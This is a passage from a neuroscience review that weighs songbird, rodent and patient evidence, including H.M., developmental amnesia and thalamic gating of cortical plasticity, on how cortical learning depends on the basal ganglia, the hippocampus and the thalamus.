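In the finch, the basal ganglia pathway makes a correction first and the cortex-like pathway stores it. In the rat, the motor cortex is necessary at first and the striatum seems to store the result. The rat experiments show that the basal ganglia can depend on the cortex to learn, but not that the cortex depends on the basal ganglia. They also don't show whether the motor cortex has to change to guide the striatum, and Wolff and colleagues leave this open. The motor cortex might learn something about the task early on, or it might supply useful signals without any plasticity of its own.

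The striatum can support some behavior without cortical guidance. Rats without a neocortex can still learn to press a lever for a reward, and they retain some ability to judge time. The motor cortex may be necessary only when an animal has to learn an unfamiliar movement that requires precise timing.

### When the motor cortex stays necessary

Other skills need the motor cortex long after an animal has learned them. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* describes mice that learned to reach for a food pellet, grasp it and bring it to the mouth. Silencing the cortex with light disrupted every stage, including those that required no fine control of the paw.

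The method may explain the different results, since Kawai's rats had time to recover from surgery. The tasks also differ, because a mouse has to reach a particular place to get a pellet, while a rat can press the lever in almost any way as long as the timing is right. One rat in Kawai's experiment supports the second explanation. It made precise movements to the lever, and its performance fell after the same kind of lesion that left the other rats' skills intact. It was only one animal, but the method can't explain why it differed from the rest.

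The effect of a basal ganglia lesion also depends on how flexible the behavior must be. Rats can perform the same sequence of movements either by following visual cues or, after long practice, automatically. Damage to the sensorimotor striatum slows their movements in both cases, but it disrupts the order only when the sequence is automatic. Similarly, a pianist may use different circuits to play a familiar piece from memory than to read unfamiliar music, even if the notes are the same.

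Results can depend on the stage of training, even when the task and method stay the same. In mice that practised a forelimb task for months, silencing the primary motor cortex with light impaired their movements in the early and middle stages but not in the late stage. Two laboratories might therefore disagree about whether a skill depends on the motor cortex because one tested its animals after two weeks and the other after several months.

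These differences explain much of the disagreement among the rodent experiments, but not why the finch's correction ends up in a cortex-like pathway and the rat's skill in the striatum. Wiring may be part of the reason. The rat's basal ganglia send signals to movement centres in the midbrain and brainstem as well as back to the cortex, so a skill stored in the striatum can control the muscles without the motor cortex. The finch's basal ganglia pathway influences song through RA, which is part of the motor pathway. The finch might therefore be a better guide to how the basal ganglia train the cortex when a behaviour can't bypass it. This is speculative, since song is a specialized behaviour and the finch had already learned the song that the researchers modified.

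The striatum's role also depends on whether a movement is natural or part of a task. Neuroscience News' *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills* describes how Kiah Hardcastle and colleagues compared rats exploring freely with rats performing a learned motor task. The sensorimotor striatum was essential for the task movements but not for the natural ones, and its neurons represented the two kinds of movement differently. Studying walking or grooming would therefore reveal little about how the basal ganglia contribute to a new skill.

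### Rewarding activity in the cortex

To test whether the cortex needs the basal ganglia to learn, researchers need a task that another structure can't take over from the cortex. A brain interface provides one by rewarding an animal for activity in the cortex itself. In *Corticostriatal plasticity is necessary for learning intentional neuroprosthetic skills* (2012), Koralek, Jin and colleagues connected neurons in the primary motor cortex of rodents to a computer that played a tone. The tone's pitch depended on how the neurons fired, and the animal had to shift it to one of two targets, which didn't require moving its body.

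As the animals improved, more neurons in the striatum changed their firing as the tone reached a target, and activity in the striatum became more closely related to activity in the motor cortex. Many synapses need NMDA receptors to change their strength. In animals that lacked these receptors in the striatum, the relationship between activity in the cortex and striatum did not develop normally, and the animals had trouble learning to control the tone.

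This is stronger evidence than the lever experiments provide that learning in the cortex depends on the striatum. The tone follows the activity of cortical neurons, so the animal can succeed only if those neurons change their activity. Learning also suffered when synapses in the striatum couldn't change normally, so the striatum has to do more than pass on a fixed signal.

Even so, the cortex might not be storing what the animal learned. The striatum could learn which cortical activity produces the right tone and push the motor cortex towards that activity on every attempt. The animal would then improve without any change in cortical synapses, much as the finch's pitch changed on the first day before the motor pathway did. Blocking the output of the basal ganglia in a trained animal would distinguish these possibilities. If the animal could still control the tone, the correction would probably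 have moved into the cortex. If it lost control until the output was restored, the cortex would still have been relying on the basal ganglia for that control.

*Cortico-Striatal Circuits are a Key Component of Learning in brain-machine interface tasks*, a later IEEE Brain article on this research, proposes that the connection from cortex to striatum is part of a larger circuit that retrains cortical output based on its results. Other experiments support parts of this proposal. *Evolution of Gross Forelimb and Fine Digit Kinematics during Skilled Reaching Acquisition* cites work on rats in which inactivating the sensorimotor striatum disrupted motor cortex activity during reaching, so the striatum influences the cortex at least while the animal is moving. However, the coordinated activity of the two regions did not differ between successful and failed reaches, which is surprising if that activity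 gives the cortex information about which movements succeed.

Some of the changes needed for skill learning take place after practice. *Coupling between motor cortex and striatum increases during sleep over long-term skill* followed six rats for 5 to 14 days as they learned to reach through a small window for food. Activity in the motor cortex and striatum became more closely linked during sleep as training continued. Blocking NMDA receptors in the striatum outside the training sessions disrupted learning. The drug was not acting during the reaches, so clumsiness or reduced interest in the food is a less likely explanation.

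The rodent experiments also resemble the songbird ones in how variability changes. In *Corticostriatal dynamics encode the refinement of specific behavioral variability during skill learning*, Santos, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) trained mice to press a lever in increasingly fast sequences. Early in training, the firing of neurons in both the motor cortex and the striatum varied widely from one attempt to the next. This variation later fell, although average firing rates stayed the same. The speed of the mice's pressing also became less variable, while the duration of the sequences became more variable. Plasticity between cortex and striatum was necessary for the speed to become more consistent, which suggests that this plasticity helps reduce variation in the aspects of behavior that affect reward.

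These findings make it less likely that training runs in only one direction between the basal ganglia and the cortex. In *Reward-driven adaptation of movements requires strong recurrent basal ganglia–cortical loops*, Leblois, Boraud and Hansel (2025) argue that changes in the connections from cortex to striatum could help an animal learn movements that later don't need basal ganglia output, but only if strong loops link the two structures. In such a loop, the striatum evaluates activity from the cortex, and the result changes what the cortex does next. A reconstruction might therefore need some version of the loop during learning, even if the finished skill could run without it.

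### Which region changes first

Recording from the cortex and striatum at the same time seems to be a simpler way to find out which trains the other. Andalman and Fee cite Pasupathy and Miller's (2005) recordings from the prefrontal cortex and striatum as evidence that learning changes activity in the basal ganglia first. We would expect this order if the basal ganglia trained the cortex.

But the order of changes is weak evidence by itself. The striatum might change first just because it learns faster from rewards, without causing the change in the prefrontal cortex. A region that nobody recorded from might also have changed earlier and affected both. The songbird experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers removed the basal ganglia's contribution and measured what was left in the motor pathway.

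The result can also depend on where in the striatum the electrodes are. *Reopening Motor Learning Windows*, a 2026 review, describes experiments on monkeys in which damage to the front of the striatum impaired the learning of new movement sequences but spared familiar ones. Damage further back abolished familiar sequences. The striatum might therefore appear to lead the cortex in recordings from the front and to follow it in recordings from the back.

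The division is less clear in rats. Wolff and colleagues damaged the inner part of the striatum, which other researchers had linked to early learning. The rats performed worse than controls at first but mastered the lever task after about as many attempts. A region that is active early can therefore speed up the beginning of learning without being necessary for the final skill.

### Faulty output and missing output

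Many well-learned movements don't need the output of the basal ganglia, yet brief changes in that output can have large effects. In *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, Ruan and Yin (2026) altered activity in the main output nucleus, part of the substantia nigra, during skilled reaching. A pause of 12.5 milliseconds was enough to abort a movement. A burst of the same length made the movement faster and changed its path, but didn't change the order of its parts.

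This shows that the basal ganglia can influence a movement in progress, but not that the movement requires them. A sudden pause in the nucleus's output releases its targets from inhibition mid-reach, leaving them no time to adjust as they would after a lesion.

Adult songbirds show a similar contrast. They can sing a learned song without the basal ganglia pathway, but when Xiao, Merullo and colleagues reduced the activity of the gene FoxP2 in the basal ganglia, the birds had trouble starting and ending their songs and keeping the syllables in order (*Expression of FoxP2 in the basal ganglia regulates vocal motor sequences in the adult songbird*, 2021). Artificially activating dopamine signals while they sang also made them repeat syllables. A faulty signal from the basal ganglia can evidently disrupt a learned behaviour more than losing the signal does.

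The same principle may explain why destroying part of the pallidum, an operation called pallidotomy, can relieve some symptoms of Parkinson's disease. According to one theory, the disease produces abnormal activity patterns in the basal ganglia, and the operation prevents them from disrupting the cortex. If so, a patient who moves better afterwards has lost a harmful signal. The improvement would not show that a healthy cortex could do without the basal ganglia, particularly when learning something new.

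Learning is also difficult to measure in people with these diseases, because someone who moves slowly may improve less for that reason alone. In *Learning fast accurate movements requires intact frontostriatal circuits*, Shabbott, Ravindran and colleagues (2013) tried to separate poor learning from poor movement. They compared how people with a basal ganglia disorder and healthy volunteers learned to reach quickly and accurately, and accounted for poor movement using the normal variation in people's initial performance. They concluded that this learning requires intact circuits between the frontal cortex and the striatum. This agrees with the animal experiments, but a disease that damages the circuit can't show whether healthy people store the new skill in the cortex, the striatum or both.

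## Memory patients and experiments on the hippocampus

People with hippocampal damage can still walk, talk and reason normally, so researchers can measure what they learn without having to allow for slow or clumsy movement. Studies of these patients have helped to test whether the cortex can acquire lasting knowledge without the hippocampus, or can only keep what it acquired with the hippocampus's help.

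### Patient H.M.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Researchers called the man, Henry Molaison, H.M. until he died in 2008. The operation reduced his seizures, but afterwards he forgot new events almost as soon as they happened. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that he read the same magazines over and over without finding them familiar. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he didn't remember having eaten. Ten months after his family moved to a new house on the same street, he still hadn't learned the address, though he remembered the old one perfectly.

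About 20 months after the operation, his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before it, and extensive tests found no problems with perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But he scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of about 100. He could still keep a three-digit number in mind for several minutes if nobody distracted him. The cortex therefore doesn't seem to need the hippocampus for perception, reasoning or conversation.

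Scoville and Milner compared H.M. with nine other patients who had had similar operations. All eight patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides had memory problems. One woman, who had lost only tissue in and around the amygdala, scored 125 on the memory scale, and another, who had lost the hippocampus on one side, had no lasting impairment. This suggests that damage to the hippocampus caused the memory problems, but no surgeon had removed it from both sides without also removing some of the surrounding tissue.

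Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014), in *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning*, photographed H.M.'s brain 2,401 times as they sliced through it. About 2 cubic centimetres of hippocampus had survived on each side, more than earlier scans had suggested. But only 1.7 per cent of the entorhinal cortex remained on the left and 6.5 per cent on the right, so the surviving hippocampus had lost most of its connection with the neocortex. H.M.'s hippocampus was therefore closer to disconnected than to absent. Disconnection is a good test of whether the cortex needs its loop with the hippocampus, but H.M.'s surgery also removed neighbouring tissue that might do some learning of its own.

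H.M. kept his general knowledge from before the operation, so the cortex can evidently hold old facts without the hippocampus. He could also learn new skills, such as tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having done it before. These skills are weak evidence about learning in the cortex, because they may depend on changes in the striatum or the cerebellum, as the rats' lever routine seemed to depend on the striatum. His perceptual learning is stronger evidence, because he got better at perceiving things he had seen before, which probably required changes in the sensory areas of the cortex.

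He found new facts much harder to learn. Over the years he picked up a few scraps of information about celebrities, probably because he came across them so often. He also drew an accurate floor plan of a bungalow he had moved into five years after the operation, but by then he had been walking through its rooms for eight years.

It is less clear whether the cortex can hold old personal memories by itself. Scoville and Milner thought that H.M.'s early memories were intact, but Annese and colleagues report that he had only general knowledge of people and places from that time and couldn't recall particular events. Steinvorth (2005) describes two competing theories. In the standard theory of consolidation, the cortex eventually supports both old facts and old events without the hippocampus. In multiple trace theory, the cortex eventually supports only facts without it, and remembering an event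 always requires the hippocampus or neighbouring regions. If multiple trace theory is right, the cortex has an operating dependence on the hippocampus for remembering events but not for knowing facts.

### Children who grow up with damaged hippocampi

H.M.'s cortex had 27 years to learn with the help of a hippocampus, so people who lost much of their hippocampus in childhood provide a harder test. If the cortex can learn facts only by gradually taking them over from the hippocampus, a child with such damage should have great difficulty learning to speak and know little about the world.

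Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues (1997), in *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory*, described three young people with damage to both hippocampi. One was injured at birth, one by age four and one at age nine. None could reliably remember the events of daily life, yet all attended mainstream schools, and their speech, literacy and factual knowledge were between low average and average. The researchers concluded that episodic memory (memory for particular events) depends fully on the hippocampus, while semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) depends on it less.

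Researchers now call this condition developmental amnesia. The best-known patient is Jon, who suffered a shortage of oxygen as a newborn. Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018), in *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, describe his visit to their laboratory in London when the lift at the underground station was out of order. Jon climbed 171 steps to the street, but when he arrived he said he had taken the lift. Asked how he knew, he answered, "I always take the lift!" He had learned his usual routine but could not remember climbing the steps that morning.

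The largest group in their review had 18 patients. Their average IQ was 95, but their average memory score was 61, compared with 108 for healthy volunteers. They did very well on tests of vocabulary and of how the meanings of pictures and words are related, and their reading and arithmetic were normal.

The main objection is that the patients still had some hippocampus. The 18 patients had between 38 and 72 per cent of the normal volume left. In the three patients from 1997, the hippocampus was between 43 and 61 per cent of the average size in healthy people, according to *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*. The damage may have been worse than it looks from these volumes, because the same article cites an estimate that a hippocampus that has shrunk by about 40 per cent, to 60 per cent of its normal size, has probably lost nearly all its neurons. On that estimate, the three patients from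 1997 had few working neurons left in the hippocampus, but some of the 18 could have had many more.

At least some of the remaining tissue seems to work. Jon remembers a few events from his life, and in a brain scanner his hippocampus was more active when he thought about those than when he thought about events he knew of only as facts. Patients with smaller hippocampi are also worse at recalling information unaided, which would be surprising if the remaining tissue did nothing. However, they are no worse at recognizing the right answer. Elward and Vargha-Khadem think recognition may support much of these patients' factual learning. If so, the spared tissue is probably not the main reason they know so much.

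### How the patients learn new facts

Laboratory tests show that the patients learn slowly. In one experiment, Jon and two volunteers of similar age and IQ watched newsreels of events from before they were born, such as the Hindenburg airship disaster. After one viewing, Jon recalled much less than the volunteers. After four viewings, he recalled as much as they did in an immediate test, but somewhat less a day later. When choosing from a list of answers, he did about as well as they did.

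Repetition did not always help this much. Three patients, including Jon, read short texts six times and answered questions after each reading. They could recall about 35 per cent of the information by the third reading, and further readings didn't raise this. They still knew it a week later. Another group of four patients got multiple-choice questions after each presentation instead, and later recalled 85 per cent of the answers when asked without the choices. The questions may not account for all of the improvement, because this version also added videos to the texts.

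Repetition may help because it does some of the hippocampus's normal work. According to a wider theory of fast and slow learning systems, the hippocampus repeats an experience to the cortex after the event, so that the cortex, which learns slowly, can benefit from something that happened only once. Watching a newsreel four times would supply some of that repetition. The cortex would then depend on the hippocampus partly for input, and an engineer could replace that part with a program that stores experiences and presents them again. But repetition alone isn't always enough, judging by the readers who stopped improving at 35 per cent.

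The patients seem to keep much of what they do learn. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* (Pauly-Takacs and Moulin, 2025) followed a boy, CJ, who had developed brain tumours at 11. Treatment left him with shrunken hippocampi and severe difficulty remembering events. At 15, over three weekly sessions, he learned the meanings of 12 abbreviations, such as NCP for National Car Parks. His 11-year-old sister learned them much faster. Five years later, he remembered nine and she remembered three.

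He had almost no idea where he had learned the abbreviations. He said he knew NCP from going to the car park and had known it for nine years. At the last test, he credited half of the abbreviations to Moulin, who had never attended the sessions. He had stored the facts with little or no memory of being taught them.

CJ's case is weaker evidence about the cortex than Jon's because CJ's brain damage was widespread. He was compared only with a sister four years younger, and he may have come across abbreviations such as VAT again in daily life. An experiment with Jon and eight university students casts some doubt on the idea that these patients forget less. Jon learned about half of a set of new facts over six attempts, while the students needed only three to recall them reliably. At the end of a 12-week study, Jon could recall 17 per cent of the facts from the first session and 33 per cent of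 those from the second, compared with 20 and 41 per cent for the students. The difference was no longer statistically significant, but Jon had evidently forgotten a good deal too.

Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that the students did so well at first partly because they remembered the learning session itself, and that this advantage faded. If so, the scores after 12 weeks better measure what the cortex had learned.

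Patients may also learn slightly different facts from healthy people. One patient with developmental amnesia listed as many features of things as healthy people did, but fewer that described a thing's surroundings, such as that a squid lives in the ocean. Half of the comparison group had been to university, so the difference might reflect education. If other studies confirm the difference, a cortex without a hippocampus might learn a thing's own features more easily than its surroundings.

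### When the cortex learns fast

Slow learning in these patients doesn't mean that the cortex always learns slowly. In one series of experiments, rats learned which flavour of food went with which place in an arena. *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory* explains that once rats knew a set of these pairs, they could quickly form lasting memories of new pairs compatible with the old ones. Psychologists call such a framework of earlier knowledge a schema. According to *Astrocytes in CA1 modulate schema establishment in the hippocampal-cortical neuron network*, rats with a schema needed only a single trial to learn a new pair, while rats without one needed repeated training.

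These rats still needed the hippocampus during learning. *The Hippocampus Remains Activated over the Long Term* cites Tse and colleagues as evidence that the cortex can learn fast, but describes the learning of the new pairs as dependent on the hippocampus. The fast step was consolidation. These results therefore don't show that a cortex with enough background knowledge would learn from one example by itself.

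But the hippocampus may become less important as knowledge builds up. *Development of schemas revealed by prior experience and NMDA receptor knock-out* describes the role of the hippocampus in learning as largest in animals new to experiments and smaller in experienced ones. So how fast the cortex learns may depend on what it has already learned, and a slow learning rate measured with unfamiliar material might not apply to familiar material.

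People's memories also change faster when they fit earlier knowledge. In *Schemas provide a scaffold for neocortical integration of new memories over time*, volunteers learned pairs of objects and scenes. Over three days, their memories lost detail only for pairs that made sense together. This loss was greater in people whose hippocampus and prefrontal cortex were more active together soon after learning. The hippocampus may have been helping to change the cortex during that time, but a correlation can't show this.

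The strongest claim about fast learning in human cortex concerns the precuneus, an area on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. To count as the physical trace of a memory, a change in the brain must result from learning and reflect what the person learned, last as a physical change, make remembering possible, and stay dormant when the memory isn't in use. *Cueing memory reactivation during NREM sleep engenders long-term plasticity* cites earlier work in which changes in the precuneus met all four criteria. Its own scans, from an experiment that reactivated memories during sleep, showed no related structural change there. The earlier work used a type of scan that detects finer changes in tissue, which might explain the difference.

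Even if the precuneus changes quickly, scans of people with a working hippocampus can't show that it would do so without one. Scanning patients such as Jon while they learn would help. If their precuneus changed as usual but they still couldn't recall the material, their cortex might be storing information that they need the hippocampus to retrieve.

### The thalamus and lasting memories

Consolidation also involves the thalamus. Toader and colleagues (2023), in *Anteromedial thalamus gates the selection and stabilization of long-term memories*, recorded activity in the circuits between the hippocampus and cortex for weeks while mice relied on memory in a virtual-reality maze. They found a memory-related signal that persisted in the anterior thalamus, a group of nuclei near its front. Inhibiting this region disrupted consolidation, while amplifying its activity helped mice keep memories they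 would otherwise have lost.

The second result is more informative because many kinds of disturbance could make a mouse forget, but few would make it remember something for longer. The thalamus therefore seems to help determine which memories last.

Terceros, Chen and colleagues from the same laboratory later looked for the genes involved (*Sequential transcriptional gates in the thalamo-cortical circuit coordinate memory stabilization*). They varied how often mice encountered each association, so that the mice formed several memories but kept only some for weeks, and compared gene activity for the memories that lasted and those that didn't. Rockefeller University's *How the brain decides what to remember* reports that the mice needed two genes in the thalamus, Camta1 and Tcf4, and one in the anterior cingulate cortex, Ash1l, to keep memories but not to form them. Camta1 acts first, then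 Tcf4, then Ash1l. Disrupting either thalamic gene weakened the functional connections between the thalamus and the cortex.

This makes it harder to treat the cortex as a separate learning system. The anterior thalamus provides a second route between the cortex and the hippocampus, which had seemed to be connected only through the entorhinal cortex. Cells along this second route also seem to change over days and weeks as a memory becomes permanent. If those changes help to determine which cortical connections last, the cortex depends on the thalamus for learning.

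A simpler possibility is that the thalamus supplies a general signal to keep whatever the cortex has recently learned. In the second experiment, the mice kept the memories of what they had encountered most often. An engineer could imitate this by counting repetitions and strengthening the memories with the highest counts. The amplification result is consistent with a general signal, since the experimenters increased the activity without supplying a detailed pattern. But the thalamus may already have been sending a detailed pattern, which the experimenters only made stronger. Silencing the anterior thalamus and stimulating the cortex evenly in its place could show whether the pattern matters.

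Priya Rajasethupathy, who leads the laboratory, told Medical Xpress (2023) that the thalamus is unlikely to be the only structure between the hippocampus and cortex that matters. *Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* states that damage to the thalamus and the tissue around it can also cause amnesia in people. This agrees with the mouse experiments, but such damage often affects several nuclei and the fibres between them, so it doesn't show that the anterior nuclei do the same job in people as in mice.

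### Slower routes and compensation

Jon's normal vocabulary can seem hard to reconcile with his slow learning in the laboratory, but a simple calculation shows how both could be true. Suppose that each time a child hears a new word, the child has a probability p of learning it for good. After n times, the probability of knowing the word is

K = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each time a healthy child hears a word there is a 20 per cent chance of learning it, and that for a child with amnesia the chance is 2 per cent. After hearing the word five times, the healthy child has a 67 per cent chance of knowing it and the child with amnesia about 10 per cent. After 300 times, both almost certainly know it. Children hear common words far more often than that, so a vocabulary test could miss a tenfold difference in the speed of learning. Normal scores therefore don't show that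 the cortex learned in the usual way or from the usual amount of experience.

The cortex may also have learned to compensate. Elward and Vargha-Khadem compare their patients with PS, a woman whose hippocampus was damaged when she was 40. She still knew the words she had learned before the damage, but was poor at learning words and famous names that appeared afterward. Elward and Vargha-Khadem suggest that a young brain can reorganize itself to learn facts without the hippocampus, while an adult brain continues to rely on the damaged circuit. Nobody has compared adults and children with such damage on the same tests, and few adults have damage limited to the hippocampus. H.M., who learned even fewer new facts, had also lost nearly all of his entorhinal cortex, while scans of the three patients from 1997 found the areas around the hippocampus unaffected. The slower way of learning facts may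 depend on those areas.

If reorganization explains the difference, it must remain possible well into childhood. In *Developmental amnesia*, Vargha-Khadem, Salmond and colleagues compared six children injured before their first birthday with five injured between the ages of 6 and 14. Both groups had essentially the same pattern of poor memory for events and good factual knowledge. However, the older children had learned a lot before their injuries, which could have raised their scores. CJ's teachers thought that his good marks came mostly from what he already knew.

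Healthy infants provide some evidence that the slower route isn't only a response to injury. *When the brain, but not the person, remembers* describes how they learn a vast number of words and concepts before they start to form lasting memories of events, somewhere between the ages of three and seven. The hippocampus is still developing during those years. It might already help with learning words, but evidently children can learn them before it supports adult-like memory for events.

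An engineer may not care whether healthy people use the slower route, as long as a cortex can learn that way. Jon's case suggests that a reconstruction without a hippocampus could acquire language and general knowledge from enough repeated experience, though it would probably learn little from single events. But if Jon's brain had to reorganize to do this, a copy of an ordinary adult cortex might learn more like PS, and the engineer would need to know what had changed in Jon's brain.

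## Which signals make cortical synapses change

In the most direct tests of learning dependence, some laboratories have recorded from synapses or controlled the signals that reach them during learning. Behavioural tests of patients such as Jon can't show which synapses changed or what made them change.

A signal from outside could affect a cortical synapse in two ways. A permissive signal only allows change, and activity within the cortex determines which synapses change and in which direction. An instructive signal determines the change itself. In the simple rule that strengthens a synapse between jointly active neurons, a permissive signal would be one extra factor, g:

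Δw = g · η · x · y

Here g is 1 while change is allowed and 0 the rest of the time, and it has the same value for every synapse in a region. An engineer could replace g with a switch if they knew when to turn it on. An instructive signal might need a different value for each neuron, some of them negative, like the optimizer's corrections in the cup-recognizing network.

### The two ends of a cortical neuron

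The main output neurons of the cortex have their cell bodies in layer 5. Short dendrites, the branches that receive signals, spread around the cell body. One long dendrite rises towards the surface and splits into a tuft of fine branches in layer 1. This layer contains few cell bodies but many fibres from distant regions, including the higher-order thalamus and areas that deal with memory.

A signal that arrives in layer 1 fades as it travels down the long dendrite, so by itself it rarely makes the neuron fire. But a zone near the dendrite's main branching point can produce its own electrical event, called a plateau potential, in which calcium flows in and the voltage stays high for a while. In brain slices, this occurs when the neuron has just fired and input reaches the tuft at almost the same moment. The neuron then fires a rapid burst instead of a single impulse.

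A small rise in calcium at an active synapse tends to weaken it, and a large rise tends to strengthen it. Signals in layer 1 could therefore help determine whether a neuron's synapses change, even if those signals have little influence on whether the neuron fires.

The two ends of the neuron may be less separate in a living brain than this suggests. In *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025) labelled fibres in rats from the first-order thalamic nucleus for the whiskers. They mapped 13,296 contacts between these fibres and ten output neurons in layer 5. About 60 per cent of the contacts were near the cell body, but on the long dendrite they were densest about 100 micrometres below the main branching point, close to the zone where plateau potentials start.

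The researchers also recorded from 25 such neurons in anaesthetized rats while a puff of air moved the whiskers. The neurons responded with a single impulse 89 per cent of the time and with a burst of two or three otherwise. Detailed computer models of three of the neurons suggested that the bursts occur because the thalamic input activates the zone weakly but quickly, which lets the touch signal combine with signals that reach other layers during or even before the touch. Bast and colleagues tested this mechanism by manipulating the neurons with light in living rats, and concluded that the thalamus couples the two ends.

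This is evidence about firing, because nobody measured whether any synapse changed. The thalamic nucleus also passes on touch signals from the whiskers, so the result could simply reflect the cortex's dependence on its input. It does show that the thalamus can reach the part of the neuron where calcium enters.

### A thalamic gate in touch cortex

Neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the mouse's touch cortex seldom fire, which is a problem for the idea that synapses strengthen when the two neurons they connect are both active. In *Sensory-evoked LTP driven by dendritic plateau potentials in vivo*, Gambino, Pagès and colleagues (2014) recorded from inside these neurons in living mice while moving the whiskers rhythmically. A minute of this strengthened the neurons' responses to the whiskers for some time afterwards, even though the neurons hadn't fired.

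Plateau potentials, rather than firing, seem to have triggered the strengthening. When Gambino and colleagues used light to activate neurons in POm, the higher-order thalamic nucleus for touch, plateau potentials appeared in the cortex. When they inhibited POm during the whisker movements, the plateaus disappeared and the responses did not grow stronger. POm also affects larger changes in the cortex. If an animal loses all but two of its whiskers, the cortical areas that respond to those two partly merge, and plateaus driven by POm become more common. Blocking the plateaus restores the usual separation.

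Williams and Holtmaat (2019), in *Higher-Order Thalamocortical Inputs Gate Synaptic Long-Term Potentiation via Disinhibition*, worked out part of the circuit in brain slices. They used an electrode to stimulate layer 4, which receives the touch signal, and flashes of light to stimulate POm's fibres. They paired these pulses eight times a second for one minute. Afterwards, pulses to layer 4 produced larger responses in the neurons above it (8 cells, p = 0.04). Responses to POm's fibres did not change significantly, so the strengthening was in connections within the cortex.

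To test whether POm was necessary, the researchers gave its neurons an artificial receptor that made their fibres less likely to release transmitter when a drug was present. With the drug, the same pairing did not significantly strengthen the layer 4 connections. The drug made no difference in slices without the receptor. Without this suppression, stimulating layer 4 alone strengthened connections in four of seven cells, but the electrode may have excited POm fibres passing through the layer. When POm was suppressed, the average response no longer increased.

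POm acts partly by reducing inhibition. One type of inhibitory neuron, which biologists call SST cells, suppresses the upper dendrites of the excitatory neurons. A second type, VIP cells, suppresses the SST cells. POm excites the VIP cells strongly, so its effect along this route is

POm → VIP → SST → dendrite: (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1

Williams and Holtmaat tested each link with the same kind of receptor:

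| What the researchers suppressed | What they stimulated | Did layer 4 connections strengthen? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Layer 4 and POm | Yes |
| POm | Layer 4 and POm | No |
| VIP cells | Layer 4 and POm | No |
| SST cells | Layer 4 and POm | Yes |
| SST cells and POm | Layer 4 | No |

The last row shows that reducing inhibition isn't enough by itself. The excitatory neurons also need direct excitation from POm. A "no" means the researchers found no significant strengthening. They could have missed a small effect, because these comparisons used only six to eight cells each.

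The slices seem to be a fair model of what happens in the animal. When Williams and Holtmaat moved a mouse's whiskers for ten minutes before preparing the slices, the pairing no longer had any effect, presumably because the whisker movements had already strengthened the same synapses.

In these experiments POm's signal looks permissive. It allowed connections from layer 4 to strengthen, but layer 4's activity determined which ones did. POm's widely branching fibres also suit a general permissive signal better than separate instructions. Evenly spaced flashes of light on the fibres could replace the signal, even though their pattern did not depend on what the cortex was doing.

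An engineer might still need to copy more than a switch. Zhang and Bruno (2019), in *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger and longer lasting*, found that activating POm's fibres in rats produced a quick excitatory response in cortical neurons, then a later one that could last up to a second. Inactivating the cell bodies in POm abolished the later response but not the quick one, so the fibres alone can't fully substitute for the nucleus.

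POm's connections with the cortex also change during learning, so the strength of its gating depends on experience. *A Translaminar Cortical Circuit Driven by Higher Order Thalamus* reports that when animals learned an association, the synapses from POm to layer 5 grew stronger at about the time the animals first showed signs of learning. Synapses in layer 2, both from POm and from within the cortex, changed only after longer training. This order fits the idea that the thalamus starts the process, although an early change doesn't have to cause a later one.

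Cortical synapses may not all need POm to change. The isolated slices that learned the interval between red and blue light had no thalamus. Light made the neurons in those slices fire directly, so they may not have needed the extra excitation that POm provides in a living animal, where the same neurons are mostly quiet.

### A memory signal in layer 1

The perirhinal cortex, a strip near the hippocampus, is the last stage on one route from the hippocampus back to the sensory areas. Many of its fibres end in layer 1. Doron, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Perirhinal input to neocortical layer 1 controls learning*, tested whether learning depends on these fibres. They passed weak electrical pulses into the touch cortex of mice and rewarded the animals with water for licking in response. Because the signal started at the electrode, the researchers knew where in the cortex to look for the effects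 of learning.

They gave perirhinal neurons an artificial inhibitory receptor and injected the matching drug into layer 1 of the touch cortex, to suppress the perirhinal fibres there without affecting the rest of the perirhinal cortex. Control mice got the drug without the receptor. Each mouse's score was the number of pulses it responded to minus the number it missed, divided by the total. In the first session, six control mice averaged 0.48 and seven mice with suppressed fibres averaged −0.03 (p = 0.0047). The controls therefore responded to 74 per cent of the pulses, and the other mice to about 49 per cent.

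Five untrained mice responded to only 23 per cent. The mice with suppressed fibres may therefore have learned a little, or they may just have licked more often because they knew the spout gave water.

Suppressing the same perirhinal fibres had no effect in animals that already knew the task. Doron and colleagues also found that about 10 per cent of layer 5 neurons came to respond more strongly during learning, firing in rapid bursts, and that suppressing the fibres prevented this. Activating inhibitory neurons that target the dendrites also impaired learning, even though it left the perirhinal cortex untouched. In trained animals, making a single layer 5 neuron fire in bursts was enough to bring out the learned response, while making it fire regularly was not.

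This is some of the best evidence that cortical learning can depend on a signal from the memory system, because the signal reaches a known layer and the animal needs it to learn the task but not to perform it. The published abstract describes this kind of learning as dependent on the hippocampus, and Doron and colleagues conclude that information from the hippocampus arrives through layer 1. But the fibres come from the perirhinal cortex, which might supply something useful without the hippocampus, and patients such as Jon may rely on that.

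The experiment shows that the signal has to be present, but that would be true whether the signal was permissive or instructive. To show that it is instructive, an experimenter would have to change its content and find that the animal learns something different. The perirhinal cortex does seem to carry information that could instruct learning. Lee, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Perirhinal cortex learns a predictive map of the task environment*, report that its neurons signal when a sensation differs from what the animal expected.

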